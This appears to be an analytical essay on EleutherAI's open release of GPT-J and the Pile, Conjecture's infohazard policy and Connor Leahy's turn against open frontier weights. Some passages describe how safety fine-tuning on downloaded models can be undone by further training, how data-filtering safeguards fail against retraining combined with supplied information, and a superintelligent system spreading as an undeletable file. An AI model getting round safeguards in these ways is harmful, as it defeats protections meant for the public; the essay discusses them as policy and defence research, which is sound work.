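EleutherAI's data and tools are the better evidence for the critics. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier used "diffusion cascade" for the way published datasets, software and smaller models help other developers reproduce a large model that its owner has kept private. The Pile fits this description. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on a subset of it, which Cottier thought may have saved Meta more than a week, and the first version of Meta's Llama used the Pile's collection of books. Cottier recommended that developers stop publishing large new datasets and offer controlled access to them instead.

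Still, the saving was probably small for a company like Meta. Cottier estimates that the computing for a GPT-3-like project cost about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text, so a company that could afford the computing could also afford to collect the text. The Pile would have made more difference to groups that had free computing but no staff to collect data, and those groups were not leading the race.

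### How long the gap would have lasted

If EleutherAI had kept its models private, researchers would have had to wait for someone else to release similar ones. In early 2022 Black and colleagues listed the other public models of this type that were larger than GPT-2. The list included Megatron-LM, which they said didn't work with the code supplied, and PanGu-α, a mainly Chinese-language model with 13 billion parameters. The first convincing English substitutes for GPT-J were Meta's FairSeq models, released about six months later.

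Without GPT-NeoX-20B, people would have waited even less time for a substitute. In May 2022, three months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Meta published OPT and let anyone download the smaller versions. In July, the BigScience project published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download.

So the weights gave researchers perhaps three to six extra months. That estimate is too low if EleutherAI's example sped up the projects that followed. Meta could draw on the Pile, and EleutherAI says its members helped start or contributed to BLOOM. Cottier saw all three projects as part of one reaction against the secrecy of the leading laboratories. Without EleutherAI, that reaction might have started later, although Meta and the French state, which paid for BLOOM's computing, had their own reasons.

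A short gap between GPT-J and the next comparable open model weakens both the case that GPT-J did harm and the case that it helped research. A fraudster could soon have used another model, and Meng and Bau could have tested their method on Meta's FairSeq models. Carlini's study would have been harder to do with those models, because Meta did not publish their training data. EleutherAI's most distinctive contribution was therefore probably releasing models together with their training data, and the data also did the most to help other developers.

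### Trazzi's estimate

Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy for a podcast in 2022, tried to quantify the releases' effects. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as harmful as that paper and +1 means a benefit of the same size. For each of eight effects, he gave a range intended to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
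|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models it might release later with the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| *Releases and scaling together* | *−1.9* | *−0.025* |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
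| Interesting alignment researchers in existing AI methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where both groups talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| *Drawing people into alignment together* | *0.9* | *3.3* |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". In the subtotals, which are not Trazzi's, the releases and the interest in scaling come out below zero even at the favourable end of the range. The total is positive only because people changed their minds or their jobs. By these numbers, EleutherAI's community did good, while its publishing did a little harm. The 2021 post had instead defended release by pointing to the research the weights would allow.

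As Trazzi acknowledged, adding up the ends of the ranges doesn't give an 80% range for the total. It would do so only if all the effects rose and fell together. To reach −1 that way, all eight effects would have to land at the bottom of their ranges. If the effects are independent, such extreme totals are very unlikely, because a bad result on one will usually be offset by a better result on another. Assuming independence and bell-shaped uncertainty, the 80% range for the total is about 0.3 to 2.0, which is entirely positive.

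Better arithmetic therefore makes EleutherAI look better, but the inputs are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The positive items overlap, because a researcher who joined the server, grew interested in alignment and changed jobs could count under three of them. Some of those people already cared about alignment and might have changed jobs anyway. The table also omits Stability AI, though Mostaque recruited from the same community that produced the benefits. In EleutherAI's favor, the largest possible harm was from future models, and EleutherAI soon stopped building bigger ones. Nobody knows the size of the table's unit, which makes it hard to compare EleutherAI with anything outside the table.

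### EleutherAI's case for openness after Leahy

Stella Biderman, Leahy's successor as head of EleutherAI, made the argument to senators in the autumn of 2023, during Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forum meetings. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told them that closed models are no safer than open ones and that their dangers are just harder to see. Biderman argued that companies' safety filters were easy to get round, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested them. With an open model and its data, anyone could check whether their own writing was in the training set, or whether the model had made up an answer or copied it.

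Much of the statement is about national advantage. Biderman asked for public money for computing and for clearer copyright law, and warned that only the smallest of the five largest public language models came from the United States. Google had kept Minerva, its mathematics model, private, so EleutherAI was reproducing it for mathematicians to use. The statement comes closer to the first meaning of "accelerationist" than anything in the 2021 post, since Biderman clearly wanted some uses of AI to spread faster. Wanting better tools for mathematicians is very different from wanting AGI sooner, though a senator could easily have missed the distinction.

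In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), one of whom is at EleutherAI, argue that secrecy about how companies build and run their models threatens the conclusions researchers draw from those models.

EleutherAI has also begun to work on the weakest point in its original case, which is that users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Developers usually add these safeguards after the main training, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo them because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

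The team chose to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on related topics. A program first searched the training text for suspicious terms and passed every document with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on all of it.

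Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the forbidden subject, with no observed loss of other abilities. The models also resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. This is an advance for anyone who wants to publish weights responsibly, though the models were small and weak by 2025 standards.

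A major limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering can also do little about a tool like WormGPT, because writing a fraudulent invoice takes no special knowledge.

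## How Leahy came to favour secrecy and oppose open frontier weights

While EleutherAI worked on publishing weights more safely, Leahy moved towards secrecy. His shift involved three separate questions: whether releasing GPT-J had been wrong, whether research should be private by default, and whether anyone should publish the weights of a frontier model. He seems never to have concluded that releasing GPT-J was wrong. He adopted privacy by default in 2022. By then he already opposed releasing a model more capable than the existing frontier, but he only later asked governments to intervene.

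### Private by default

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, an alignment research company, in April 2022. When a reader asked about publication, Leahy answered that Conjecture would not release its models by default, though it might release some after consulting alignment researchers elsewhere. EleutherAI would continue as before.

His main reason was that spreading information is "a one-way street". A company can still publish later if it waits, but can't take back what it has published. He thought EleutherAI had done well at holding back risky discoveries for a group that worked in public, but there were obvious limits to what such an open community could keep secret.

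Leahy also expected alignment research to produce risky discoveries. Making a model better at doing what people want usually makes it more useful. In his 2022 interview with Trazzi, he imagined researchers changing a network to make it easier to interpret and finding that the change also made it five times more efficient. He compared the new policy to a seat belt and still expected to publish most of Conjecture's interpretability work.

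He wanted staff to be able to raise such worries without harming their careers. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper and met resistance from colleagues in capabilities research. The paper is a good example of what worried him because it showed how to better balance model size and training data, which made GPT-3-like models much cheaper to train.

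Conjecture also planned for AGI arriving within five years, which Leahy thought was worth doing even if the chance was only 30%. If AGI is five years away, a discovery that brings it six months closer removes a tenth of the remaining time.

Leahy had not retracted the case for release. In another answer that April, he repeated that the danger of large language models came from knowing that they were possible and that scaling worked. He thought that access to weights would help alignment research more than it would hasten AGI. He was now at least weighing the effect on AGI timelines, which the 2021 post had not mentioned.

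### What Leahy conceded about GPT-J

Leahy told Trazzi that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but he didn't think it was. He cited the fact-editing research from David Bau's laboratory and the use of GPT-Neo models by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He also valued the practical knowledge he had gained, which had helped him set up Conjecture. However, EleutherAI would have gained that knowledge from building the models even if it had kept them private.

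He also said that EleutherAI had made at least two capabilities discoveries before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, which helps with multi-step problems. EleutherAI later published the idea. The episode supports Leahy's claim that the group never believed in releasing everything. But anyone with access to a good enough model could have found the technique by trying different prompts, so secrecy could only have delayed others briefly.

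### The infohazard policy

On 29 July 2022 Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information whose spread may cause harm, but Conjecture used the term only for information that could speed up progress towards AGI, such as code that trains networks faster. It even included its own interest in a technique somebody else had already published, because news of that interest would draw attention to the technique.

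Conjecture's secrecy fits the 2021 argument surprisingly well. If most of the damage from GPT-3 came from people learning that such a model worked, then revealing a new idea is more dangerous than releasing another copy of an old model. The same premise could have led Leahy both to publish GPT-J's weights and to keep Conjecture's research secret.

The policy had three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
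|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another laboratory | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

Every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and what they could tell others. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", had access to all of them, and Alfour was next in line for the role. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

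Conjecture used a simple calculation to argue for keeping the lists short. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is about 21% for 30 people (0.95³⁰) and 81% for four. This assumes that people leak independently, but the case for short lists doesn't depend on that.

Suppose a researcher on a public interpretability project notices that removing one component lets a small model train twice as fast. She tells her project lead or Leahy privately, and they start a separate secret project with an access document that names the three of them. They move her notes to a restricted folder and discuss the finding mostly in person. She may tell colleagues that she works on a secret project, but nothing more.

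She then needs an engineer to test the finding on a larger model. She asks the project lead and informs everyone on the list. If anyone objects, Leahy decides, and he can veto the engineer even if nobody objects. At a conference, a stranger describes nearly the same idea to her. She can listen, but she can't discuss her project, even if she may never meet the stranger again.

If the larger model also trains faster, the finding stays secret. If the effect disappears, the team may want to publish it as a curiosity. All four people must agree to make it private, and then everyone on the project must agree to make it public. They also need the approval of most of the outside advisers. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky for this role, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

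Conjecture asked staff to be honest about having secrets. If somebody asked directly, staff should admit that a policy stopped them from answering and explain why. But it also advised them, in most cases, to avoid implying that infohazards existed and to talk about other work. Staff could follow both instructions, but only outsiders who already suspected a secret would know to ask.

### Objections to the policy

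Commenters worried that the policy would be slow. Consulting outside advisers can stretch a decision from days to months, and because every project member has a veto, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Conjecture had anticipated some of this and described the time its process takes as "a feature and not a bug". The delay is reasonable for a dangerous finding, but it would also hold up useful safety results.

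A more serious objection was that only Leahy could see everything. One commenter pointed out that he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested giving a second person full access. The anonymous critics of June 2023 worried more that staff might not know enough about the company's work to tell whether it was adding to AI risk. Leahy would also decide whether a leak was deliberate, and deliberate leaks were grounds for dismissal.

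Conjecture had one coordinator because it believed that whoever steers the company needs to know what it is working on. If Leahy, the chief executive, was suspected of leaking, Alfour would judge the case, perhaps with outside reviewers. This safeguard did little to address the risk that a chief executive would keep the wrong projects secret.

The critics also noted that, to their knowledge, the policy had no legal force, and that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. Investors owned about a third of the company and might want products. Conjecture had published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account, but reputation is a weak check on secrecy. Outsiders may hear about a leak, but they can't easily find out whether a company has used a secret discovery to improve a product.

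Outsiders also had little research to judge. By 2023 Conjecture was working on "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems of limited ability that reason in humanlike steps, and it withheld details because of the policy. The critics suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers. Conjecture responded to the critique as a whole by offering public debates and proposing a questionnaire for every AI laboratory, but neither would let anyone check unpublished results.

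### The public campaign

In March 2023, Leahy left EleutherAI's leadership and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He now wanted limits on what anyone could build, which went beyond Conjecture's earlier limits on what its own staff could reveal.

In his LessWrong comments, collected on the page *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, Leahy proposed making it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought this would give people more time but would not stop improvements in software. He also suggested making developers criminally liable for any damage their models cause. Such liability would especially burden developers who release their models openly, because they would be responsible for altered copies that they could neither monitor nor switch off.

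In 2024 Leahy and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, a treatise of more than 100 pages on the risk of human extinction from AI. In March 2026, as Conjecture's work was ending, he announced that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

When Leahy and Alfour testified before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in December 2025, their answers included an argument against open frontier weights (*Evidence*, 2025). One of them, probably Leahy, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, but a superintelligent system would probably be a computer file that could spread and nobody could ever delete. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only long after training it, so they might not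 recognise the first superintelligent system in time. One of the two, probably Alfour, concluded that governments should limit open-sourcing, because "once they're there, you cannot take them back".

This is a good argument for testing a model thoroughly before publishing its weights. It doesn't show that releasing GPT-J was wrong, since a more powerful model had already been in use for a year. It is also hard to decide which weights to withhold, because any model might have some undiscovered ability. The witnesses offered no threshold, saying only that the systems and hardware that could lead to superintelligence were "a moving target".

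They were also less worried about systems short of superintelligence, because "we can put the genie back in the bottle" if something goes wrong. That reasoning doesn't apply to weights people have already downloaded. For these less capable systems, they recommended strict rules on dangerous uses and liability for developers.

In April 2026 Leahy told Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that countries should agree to prohibit superintelligence and verify one another's compliance (*Evidence*, 2026). His testimony does not mention open weights. By then they were a secondary issue for him, because an effective ban on building superintelligent systems would also prevent their release. He does not appear to have retracted the 2021 post.

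### Open weights in 2026

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones and reports that this gap has been stable for several years. If the companies that make closed models learn to align them, six months would give those companies time to warn everyone about dangerous open models and prepare defences. The essay is neutral on open weights and says an immediate ban is unnecessary, but calls it doubtful that open weights can stay acceptable in the long run.

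*Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes a lag of a year or two as ideal, because it gives society time to prepare. By that standard, six months is already rather short. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the piece would require developers to let defenders use a new model before publishing its weights.

A lag also doesn't make a model harmless. In December 2025, Leahy or Alfour told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that existing AI systems were good at hacking. If open models trail by six months, they probably reached that level by mid-2026, and attackers can train them further for hacking. Defenders can use open models too, including volunteers who maintain free software and may not have access to the strongest commercial security tools.

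The gap matters more to Leahy's campaign because open models would become the frontier if the leading companies paused for longer than six months and open developers did not. Critics had already warned in 2023 that open releases could make a moratorium very hard to enforce.

Many companies want to keep weights open. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described a letter of 24 July, organised by Microsoft, with 235 signatories including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that attackers can breach closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. They added that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, went further, defending open release at the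 frontier itself. He warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control.

Some of the signatories sell chips or rent out computers, so they profit when more people run their own models. They still make a good point that a closed model is only as safe as the company's security, since a thief who steals the weights can publish them. But the letter doesn't solve the problem that nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

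Anthropic did not sign. Willison reported that the company replied three days later, warning about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks and stating that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. A group of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request is much closer to Leahy's position than anything the large laboratories were asking for in 2021.

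Not everyone who fears AI takeover opposes open weights, either. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs do harm would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But it argues that open weights could reduce the larger risk of takeover by helping safety research and making the public more aware of AI. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation, offsetting one year of those deaths. If the releases instead raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, for instance by accelerating AI, they would double the harm. Nobody can measure effects that small, so people who agree on the risk of misuse can still disagree about whether to release the models.

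### The charge of inconsistency

The 2023 critics thought Leahy had changed his position too often for anyone to rely on Conjecture's secrecy. In 2019 he planned to release his copy of GPT-2, withheld it, and then published it after OpenAI released the original. In 2021 he argued for releasing a copy of GPT-3, and a year later he adopted one of the strictest publication policies at any AI company. The critics wrote in the discussion that he had moved between extremes without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. They suggested a cynical interpretation, that he had supported whatever his circle rewarded at the time.

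One commenter objected that criticising people for changing their minds discourages them from doing so publicly. Leahy himself replied that Conjecture did not represent a deep shift in his beliefs about open source. He wrote that EleutherAI had released particular models for particular reasons and had held other things back. On another occasion, when a reader challenged him over an old podcast remark about the race to AGI, Leahy answered that he thinks out loud and added, "I update a lot".

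The reply that release was always conditional convincingly reconciles support for releasing GPT-J with opposition to releasing frontier weights. Someone can consistently defend publishing a weak model and oppose publishing the strongest one, and the 2021 post had already ruled out releasing a truly unprecedented model.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger against Conjecture's policy of privacy by default, which reversed EleutherAI's practice of working in public and making exceptions for secrets. The critics were unfair to say that Leahy had barely explained this change, since in 2022 he had described the difficulty of keeping secrets in an open community and the risk that alignment research would produce capabilities discoveries. But these reasons also applied to EleutherAI, which he was still leading when he gave them.

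Leahy changed his mind about whether anyone can stop AI, which neither the charge nor the reply accounts for. In the 2021 paper on the Pile, he and his co-authors called halting technological development extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. By December 2025 he thought that controlling AI internationally was "tractable but hard". Giving safety researchers the weights is a sensible way to prepare for AI if nobody can stop it, but if governments can, every capable model that anyone can download makes stopping it harder.
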